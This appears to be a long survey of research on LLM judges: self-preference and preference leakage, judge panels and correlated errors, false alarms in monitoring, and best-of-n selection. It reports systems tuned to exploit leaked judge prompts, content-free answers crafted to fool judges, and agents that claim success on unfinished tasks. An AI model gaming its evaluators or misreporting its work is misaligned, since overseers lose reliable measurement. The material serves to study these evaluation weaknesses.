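A model's own writing is the style most familiar to it, but a model that picks its own answer over a rival's may be picking the better answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers of roughly equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

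Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. A vote for its own answer counted only if the model chose that answer both times. For a baseline, the researchers had each model compare equal answers by two other models and counted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated one both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

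| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Better models were not reliably fairer. A developer also cannot assume that a new version will behave like the last one, since DeepSeek V3.2 scored +22.6 and the March 2025 version scored +2.4.

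The baseline corrects for less than the paper suggests. Since the designated answer is arbitrary, the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for judges that choose by position, but not for a general preference for a style, so a model that favors bullet points and writes in them will appear to favor its own answers. The effect on a leaderboard is the same as that of true self-preference, but the remedy may differ.

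The "equal quality" label also comes from LLM judges, GPT-5 and Gemini. Three experts who sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality agreed with their judgments on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may underrate its own answers, or it may detect weaknesses in them that GPT-5 and Gemini missed.

Results were more uniform for models that judge images and text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model tested favored its own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Models built on Qwen also tended to favor one another. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't settle how common self-preference is, but they do show that developers need to measure it for the particular judge they use.

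Changing the prompt can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four models with strong self-preference choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat, where it fell by 70%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

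### Preference leakage

Keeping a model from judging its own answers doesn't prevent preference leakage, which Chehbouni and colleagues warned about. This is a judge's bias towards models trained on data it generated. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much a "teacher", the model that generates the data, favors its "student", the model trained on it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against one another.

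The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates it gets from its teacher and the rival's teacher. If GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 24% above it. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%, close to the example. A developer could reverse the result of such a comparison by changing the judge.

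| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote the data | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote the data | 2.8% |

The second row is the most awkward for developers because it means the preference persists even after passing through another model. Few companies publish where all their training data came from, so outsiders often can't tell whether a judge and a model are related. The effect isn't universal, since the score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero.

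Leakage depended heavily on the training method. It was 23.6% when students learned to imitate the teacher's answers and 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's choices between two existing answers.

Recognition doesn't seem to be why the judges favor their students, since they did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. But a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing carried traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their meaning, the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. Surface habits explain a good part of the leakage.

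The experiment shows that teacher models give conflicting verdicts on their students, but it can't show which verdicts are right because no person judged these answers. The models are also from 2024. On real leaderboards, Li and colleagues could check only a few cases. Three versions of Vicuna, which they class as a student of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on Arena, where people vote. That is a small effect from a tiny sample. By the same classification, GPT-4 was judging its own student when it praised Vicuna's answer about the Federal Reserve.

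### When the judge helps build the system

A judge is most closely related to the system it grades when it becomes part of that system. This happens in search, where a program called a reranker sorts the documents that a search engine has found. A judge that can grade documents for relevance can also sort them. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, using eight rerankers as judges. These judges matched or beat Umbrela, an established GPT-4o judge, in 40% to 50% of the comparisons with human assessments. They also rated their own reranker highest, followed by others from the same family. The judges could have passed a check against human labels without anyone noticing this bias.

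Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured the effect with entries to a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. They used Umbrela to re-sort the documents each entry had found, then scored the results with both Umbrela's labels and human labels. The re-sorted entries scored higher than the originals on the human labels, so building the judge into the system brought a real gain.

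But Umbrela could no longer measure that gain. It scored twelve of the re-sorted systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the human labels put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original entries. Umbrela's verdicts became less informative because the systems were now sorted using the same judgments that graded them.

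A system can exploit a judge even when the judge isn't part of the system. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a system that searches for documents and writes answers from them, so that it would score well with an LLM judge. It got near-perfect scores when parts of the test, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts a good answer should include, had leaked or were predictable.

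*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this could mislead a whole field. Researchers compare a judge's verdicts with people's and approve it, and developers find that building it into their systems helps. As more developers do this, the leaderboard increasingly rewards systems for matching the judge, although the original approval still looks sound. Hiding the labels or varying the prompt offers limited protection, because developers can build anything the evaluator uses into their systems.

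The article concludes that only human judgment stays outside this loop. That is true only of new human judgments, since a reward model trained on past votes can become part of a system as easily as any other judge. The article accounts for this in its practical advice by recommending fresh human assessments of the current systems in every round.

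## Does a panel of several models correct the errors of one judge?

A developer who distrusts a single LLM judge can take a majority vote of several models, hoping that the others will outvote any model that makes a mistake. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but hardly at all if they make the same ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge. Suppose three judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges the figure is 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

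The theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time. If nine independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 27% of the time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. LLM judges on a panel usually vote without consulting each other, but they have learned from much of the same text and read the same prompt and answer. A plausible error, like the one about interest rates in Vicuna's answer, could therefore mislead all of them.

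Suppose instead that 80% of the questions in the example are ordinary, and each judge gets 95% of those right. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge gets only 20% of those right. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Judges | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, some misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 80.4% |

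Adding judges to a panel corrects occasional mistakes on ordinary questions but makes a wrong majority more likely on misleading ones. A very large panel would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so it would do no better overall than a single judge.

### The 2024 proposal

The idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, who worked at Cohere, built a panel of three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared the panel with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time.

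In the main test, the judges saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The panel's verdict was the most common vote. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
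| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. On the ArenaHard prompts, where the members' scores were averaged, the panel's ranking of models correlated at 0.917 with Arena's human leaderboard, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking.

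GPT-4 was a weak baseline in the main test, though. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was relying too much on outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's lead.

Each model on the panel tended to overrate its own answers, and pooling their verdicts also reduced this favoritism. On questions that required several searches, the panel's errors in estimating other models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. A panel should help most with this kind of bias, because each member favors a different model and the biases partly cancel.

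Developers still use the design with much stronger models. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It justifies keeping all three by arguing that they disagree often enough for each to cast deciding votes, with kappas of 0.58 to 0.77 between verdicts. This shows that the third judge changes some verdicts, but not whether those changes are improvements.

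### Nine judges, two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine judges contains. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, came from seven model families. Their main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the gold label.

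For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors across 1,000 items. A correlation of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation φ̄ among *k* judges into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

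The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95. Adding more judges with that correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if each judge kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently. The table includes two more inference datasets and the pairwise benchmark RewardBench.

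| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than that member on the other three datasets. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

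Judges could err on the same items because those items are hard, even if the judges have no deeper similarity. Kohli tested this by sorting items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and letting each judge's error rate vary by group. This explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Using ten groups explained 13% to 34%, depending on the dataset. The true share may be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. But whatever the cause, when judges err together, a developer who wants correct verdicts loses the benefit of extra votes.

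Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the average correlation to 0.456. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

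More complex ways of combining the votes also brought little or no improvement. Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method, estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree with one another, without gold labels. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Giving more accurate judges more weight added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. A method that set the weights using the correlations between judges made AlphaNLI worse. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but its accuracy there, 94.1%, was still below the best single judge's 95.5%.

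### How independent is a human crowd?

Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three inference datasets, about twice as many as the model panel. This suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do, which is an argument for crowd juries.

The comparison favors people, however. Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's 100 instead of following a fixed group of raters through the dataset. These draws capture the overlap in errors that comes from hard items but miss any habits that a particular group of raters might share. The gold label was also the majority view of the same 100 people.

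Even with these advantages, ten people were worth far fewer than ten independent votes. Under the formula above, the estimates for ten raters imply error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. A crowd of any size would then be worth at most 6 to 12 independent votes on these tasks. Arena's millions of votes can measure very precisely what its voters prefer, but they can't correct a mistake that most voters make, such as overlooking a false claim.

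### Why the two studies are compatible

The 2024 study mainly compared the panel with GPT-4, although Kohli says it used the average individual judge. The study also lists results for each panel member. The panel's kappa was 0.014 higher than its best member's on Natural Questions, 0.004 higher on TriviaQA and 0.006 lower on HotpotQA.

In both studies, the panel did about as well as its best member or somewhat worse. Verga and colleagues showed that three cheap models could replace an expensive one that was poor at the task. Kohli showed that adding judges doesn't produce the large gains in accuracy that Condorcet's theorem predicts. A developer can therefore use a panel to save money without expecting such gains.

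### Newer models and other tasks

Kohli's judges are no longer the newest models, but a larger follow-up found a similar result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three kinds of inference task. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.68 votes.

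The follow-up also measured how closely the panel's votes matched the split in human opinion, rather than just the majority label. If 60 people in 100 choose one label and 40 another, a perfect panel would split the same way. The 32 models matched the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Doubling the panel to 64 would raise that number by at most about 0.1 of a person, assuming the new models resembled the old ones.

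Language inference is an unusual test for a judge, and some of its gold labels are debatable. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people who labeled the item had chosen the gold label, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The result was similar on RewardBench, where the task is much closer to ordinary judging.

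Panels also added little on other tasks. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges on closed-ended problems, and its best panel of three reached 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Debate worked worse than voting, and every debating group scored 0.69% to 3.29% below its strongest member alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a cheaper kind of grading model, so even judges of different types did not make independent errors. These results don't establish how panels perform on long essays or research reports, where a judge can go wrong in many more ways.

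Running one model several times is an even weaker substitute for a varied panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 across repeated runs on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Five runs provide as much information as about 1.4 independent votes at a correlation of 0.66, and 1.02 at 0.97.

### When a panel is still worth using

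Comparing a panel with its best member is somewhat unfair to the panel, because a developer without gold labels doesn't know which member is best. In Kohli's tests, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges' error rates on MNLI imply a mean accuracy of 67.5%, and the worst judge scored 64.4%. On MNLI, the panel would therefore be 4.5 points more accurate on average than a judge picked at random, but it would need nine times as many calls.

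A developer who has gold labels can test the judges and use the best one instead of a panel. On SNLI, this would have beaten the panel by 6.5 points and meant paying for one judge instead of nine. The test has to use the developer's own task, because a judge's rank can change a lot from one benchmark to another.

Labels can also help to choose a better panel. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. Among the panels that beat the original on accuracy, those with the most varied errors added models ranked 15th to 32nd and dropped some from the top six. These panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate than the original. Choosing replacements for accuracy alone raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. But the researchers tested the winning panels on the same items they had used to choose them, and for five judges they had 3,645 panels to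 choose from. Some of the gain is therefore luck, as it is when a developer publishes the best of many Arena scores.

### Choosing judges for each item

A fixed panel gives a judge as much influence on answers it handles badly as on answers it handles well. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix this with a system called Jury-on-Demand. For each of ten judges, the researchers, at the bank Wells Fargo, trained a small program to predict from features of the text, such as its length, complexity and topic, whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. For each item, the system then picked the judges predicted to be most reliable and gave the top ones more weight.

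One test covered whether answers were supported by the documents they drew on. The researchers measured agreement with experts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from human labels | 0.65 |
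| Judges chosen for each item | 0.68 |

This improves on the best single judge. But most of the improvement over the plain average came from learning fixed weights, and choosing judges for each item added the last 0.03. On other tasks, fixed weights did worse than the plain average, and choosing judges for each item mattered more.

The system needs human labels for training, and what it learns carries over only partly to new subjects. It also can't pick a good judge when the panel has none. All the judges examined in detail did worse on longer answers, and so did the panel.

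### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to identify and remove the errors that judges share. It treats each score as a mixture of the answer's quality, influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for longer answers, and other noise. It estimates these hidden influences from which judges' scores rise and fall together, then weights the judges to make the combined score follow quality.

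CARE can do this without gold labels, but only by assuming which hidden influence is quality. It usually picks the strongest one that the judges share. If that is a bias toward polished writing, CARE will treat polish as quality and reinforce the bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

They tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. On UltraFeedback, a collection of scored chat answers, its average error was 26.8% lower than a majority vote's but only about 9% lower than a plain average's. It was the most accurate method on five of six preference and classification datasets, though its accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was only 58%, compared with 52% for a majority vote. The published comparison leaves out the best single judge, a baseline that beat most of Kohli's methods.

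CARE did much better than majority voting on some answers that had no content and were designed to fool judges. When the whole answer was the phrase "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE never did. When it was the single word "Solution", a majority vote accepted it 56% of the time and CARE 37%.

Without gold labels, a panel's scores may not be enough to rank models correctly, even with unlimited data. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a two-level score such as pass or fail, one imperfect judge is enough if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more levels, the same scores can fit two different patterns of judge error that imply opposite rankings, and adding judges doesn't remove this ambiguity. In the paper's experiments, rankings held up under different assumptions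 about the judges on some benchmarks, including SummEval, but not on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult maths problems.

### Requiring every judge to agree

A panel can also require every judge to approve an answer before accepting it. This suits tasks where accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, such as deciding whether to run code that a model has written. Adding a judge can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it can lower the false-positive rate but can also lower the share of good answers accepted.

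Suppose each judge accepts 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. The table compares two cases. In the first, the judges' mistakes are independent. In the second, every judge accepts the same 20% of bad answers, and each independently accepts a quarter of the other bad answers.

| Judges who must agree | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted, independent mistakes | Bad answers accepted, some fool every judge |
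|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 86% | 6% | 21% |
| 6 | 74% | 0.4% | 20% |

When judges share blind spots, the first few provide nearly all the safety gain. Expanding the panel from three judges to six rejects another 12% of the good answers but hardly any more of the bad ones.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the rule on database queries written by models. Six open-weight models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop, and every possible panel of one to six of those models judged the queries. A program determined which queries were correct by running them on ten databases. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three still accepted most correct queries and accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected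 many more correct ones. The results also depended on which models were on the panel, and a panel that checked one model's queries well could be poor at checking another's.

The study covers one kind of code and one database design, and it didn't test majority voting for comparison. Kohli's data give some idea of how reliable unanimous verdicts are on another task. On MNLI, the nine judges all chose the same label for 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 9% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had made mistakes independently, only 0.02% would have been. When the judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A developer could therefore have people check only the items on which the judges disagree, but on this task people would have to check 68% of the items and would still miss 29 errors on which every judge agreed.

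## Is an accurate judge good at flagging failures and picking the best answer?

Developers often describe a judge or panel with one accuracy figure. That figure depends on how many of the test answers are bad and how much the answers differ in quality, and both can change once the judge is in use. In a live product, for example, nearly every output is acceptable, and when a judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt, the answers may all be about equally good.

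### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a product generates 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. A judge that flags 95% of bad outputs and passes 99% of good ones will flag 95 bad outputs, but also 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only about 9% of the 1,094 flagged outputs are bad.

The same judge would score 97% on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. On the live outputs it would score 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% that a judge would score if it never flagged anything.

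The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If π is the share of outputs that are bad (the base rate), *s* the share of bad outputs the judge catches and *f* the share of good outputs it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this formula to a judge that catches 95% of bad outputs.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Precision if the judge flags 1% of good outputs | Precision if it flags 0.1% |
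|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |

When failures are this rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. Even if the judge caught all 100 bad outputs, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its false alarms to a tenth would make about half of its alarms correct.

Papers on monitoring usually use "false positive" to mean a false alarm, but for rewards the term means the opposite error, a bad output accepted as good.

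*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured both kinds of error for models that look for invented or garbled citations in scientific papers. Slightly more than half of the citations in its main test were faulty. The paper gives 2% as a realistic rate for conference submissions, and the table shows what three of the models would do with 10,000 citations if 2% were faulty.

| Judge | Faulty citations caught | Sound citations flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
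|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 585 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 1,761 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 7,062 | 3% |

These rates imply that Sonnet was right on about 88% of the test and Gemini on 69%, but at the realistic rate, Gemini's flags are more often right. Sonnet would find 88 more faulty citations than Gemini, but people would have to check 1,176 more flags, about 13 for each extra fault. A conference with enough reviewers might accept that. DeepSeek catches no more than Sonnet and creates four times the work.

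The false-alarm rate can also change without the developer doing anything. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of sound citations in May 2026 and 15.4% when the researchers repeated the test in September. Extra tools can also raise the rate. In the May tests, Sonnet's rose from about 13% to 43% when it could look citations up, because models with this access tended to flag a paper as soon as one database lacked it.

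### The MagicSchool deployment

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. It uses 21 LLM judges, which it calls evaluators, to monitor the tools' output. Each looks for one kind of failure, such as harmful content, unearned praise or an answer that stops mid-sentence. Analysts review what the evaluators flag and decide whether the product needs fixing. A separate system moderates student chats in real time.

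*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate the analysts' queue. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations flagged 140,000 failures, and a second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to be sure that the answers themselves had not become worse.

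The company now has most evaluators run the same model on an answer up to five times and raise a flag only if every run fails it. The runs stop at the first pass, so most answers still need only about one call. The company also chose a model for each evaluator, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching quality and GPT-5.4 for structure and maths.

The third change softened the rubrics, so many evaluators now fail an answer only if the problem is unambiguous or affects most of the answer. The old sycophancy rubric failed any answer with three phrases of excessive praise in a short span, including warm but useful feedback on a student's work. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

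The team measured the effect using Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 2,482 invented requests designed to be difficult. Each of 21 evaluators judged every answer, giving about 52,000 verdicts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False alarms per 10,000 verdicts | 763 | 9 |

The evaluators found more real failures with far fewer flags. There was about one confirmed failure per 1,200 verdicts, close to the base rate in the opening example. The precision is about what the formula gives for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

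The 48.9% averages over evaluators whose accuracy varied widely. The two that look for malformed or cut-off answers raised 30 flags, all correct, while the one that looks for unanswered requests raised 20, all wrong. The other 18 together raised 38 flags, of which 13 were correct. These figures exclude another five evaluators, which check whether an answer followed all its instructions. Those five still flagged between 2% and 21% of answers, and the company did not count them as ready.

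The before-and-after comparison is less exact than it looks. The team checked the 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 earlier ones. It also chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases on which it reported results, so performance on new cases could be worse. Part of the gain probably comes from a narrower definition of failure. The evaluator for shallow answers flagged 55% of cases before the change and 0.12% after it. Some of the answers it now passes may well be shallow, but not shallow enough to be worth an analyst's time.

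Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. For three evaluators, flags fell by about 40% when the number of runs rose from one to three with the same rubric. Shared errors between runs of the same model probably limited the gain.

### Failures that nobody flags

A more lenient judge may miss more failures. To guard against this, MagicSchool wrote 570 answers with blatant faults, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the chatbot comments only on the writing. The evaluators caught between 73% and 100% of their cases before the changes, and all 21 caught every case afterwards.

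This is a useful safeguard against making a rubric too lenient, but it doesn't show what share of real failures the evaluators catch. The team dropped every borderline case and kept a case only if several LLM judges also agreed that it was a failure. The set therefore leaves out the failures that are hardest for LLM judges to detect. It also can't include types of failure that nobody has thought of. The smallest sets are weak evidence even about blatant failures, because catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

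To measure missed failures directly, an analyst would have to read outputs that the judge had passed. In the opening example, the judge passes almost 99,000 outputs, five of them bad, so the analyst would have to read about 20,000 to find one miss. MagicSchool tried random samples of real conversations but found too few failures to measure anything, so it turned to invented cases.

Results on constructed cases may not carry over to real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested systems that look for missing facts in AI-written clinical notes. It set each system's threshold on constructed notes, then applied it to notes from actual use. One system's detection rate rose from 25% to 52%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 2.7% to 22.4%. Some of those alarms may have been right, because the notes counted as clean could still contain omissions the reviewers had missed.

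A company can also miss failures that its judge has noticed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automatic quality check had caught two of them. In a larger, overlapping batch, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none.

The LLM judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, mostly about the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. Its rubric had no category for such problems, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The check that could fail a conversation was based only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. It didn't use the judge's scores, so a better judge would not have changed which conversations failed.

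A simple text classifier trained on examples flags some failures much better than a general-purpose LLM judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on a task they have not completed. If people could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would find 13% of these failures with the best LLM judge, barely more than the 10% they would find by choosing runs at random. With the classifier, they would find 72%, though half of its flags would be false alarms.

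### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge picks the one to use. This can improve a product without retraining the model if the judge can tell which answer is best. Developers often check the judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with reference scores across a whole test set, but that correlation is weak evidence of how well it chooses among answers to a single prompt.

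Suppose four answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and four answers to a hard question have true qualities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. A judge gives every answer to the easy question 80 out of 100 and every answer to the hard one 40. Across all eight answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.91 with true quality because they separate the easy question from the hard one. But they can't be used to pick the best answer to either question, because all four answers are tied. Choosing at random among the answers to the easy question gives an average quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

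Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, all intended to be helpful. Overall, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its four scores to isolate the differences within a prompt.

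Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. With these shares, the overall correlation splits into two parts:

$$0.47 \approx \underbrace{0.53 \times \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}}_{\text{between prompts: } 0.41} + \underbrace{0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}}_{\text{within prompts: } 0.06}$$

The 0.53 is the correlation between prompt averages, inferred from the other figures. Only 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt, so a judge unable to do this could still have reached 0.41.

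Landesberg measured the practical result as recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random pick}}$$

In the example with the easy question, a judge that tied only the top two answers would get an average quality of 0.80 and a recovery of about 37%. Landesberg's judge recovered 21%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from choosing randomly among four answers.

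If scores are normally distributed and there are no ties, recovery equals the correlation within prompts, so it would be 27% here. Ties explain at least some of the shortfall. The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of pairs.

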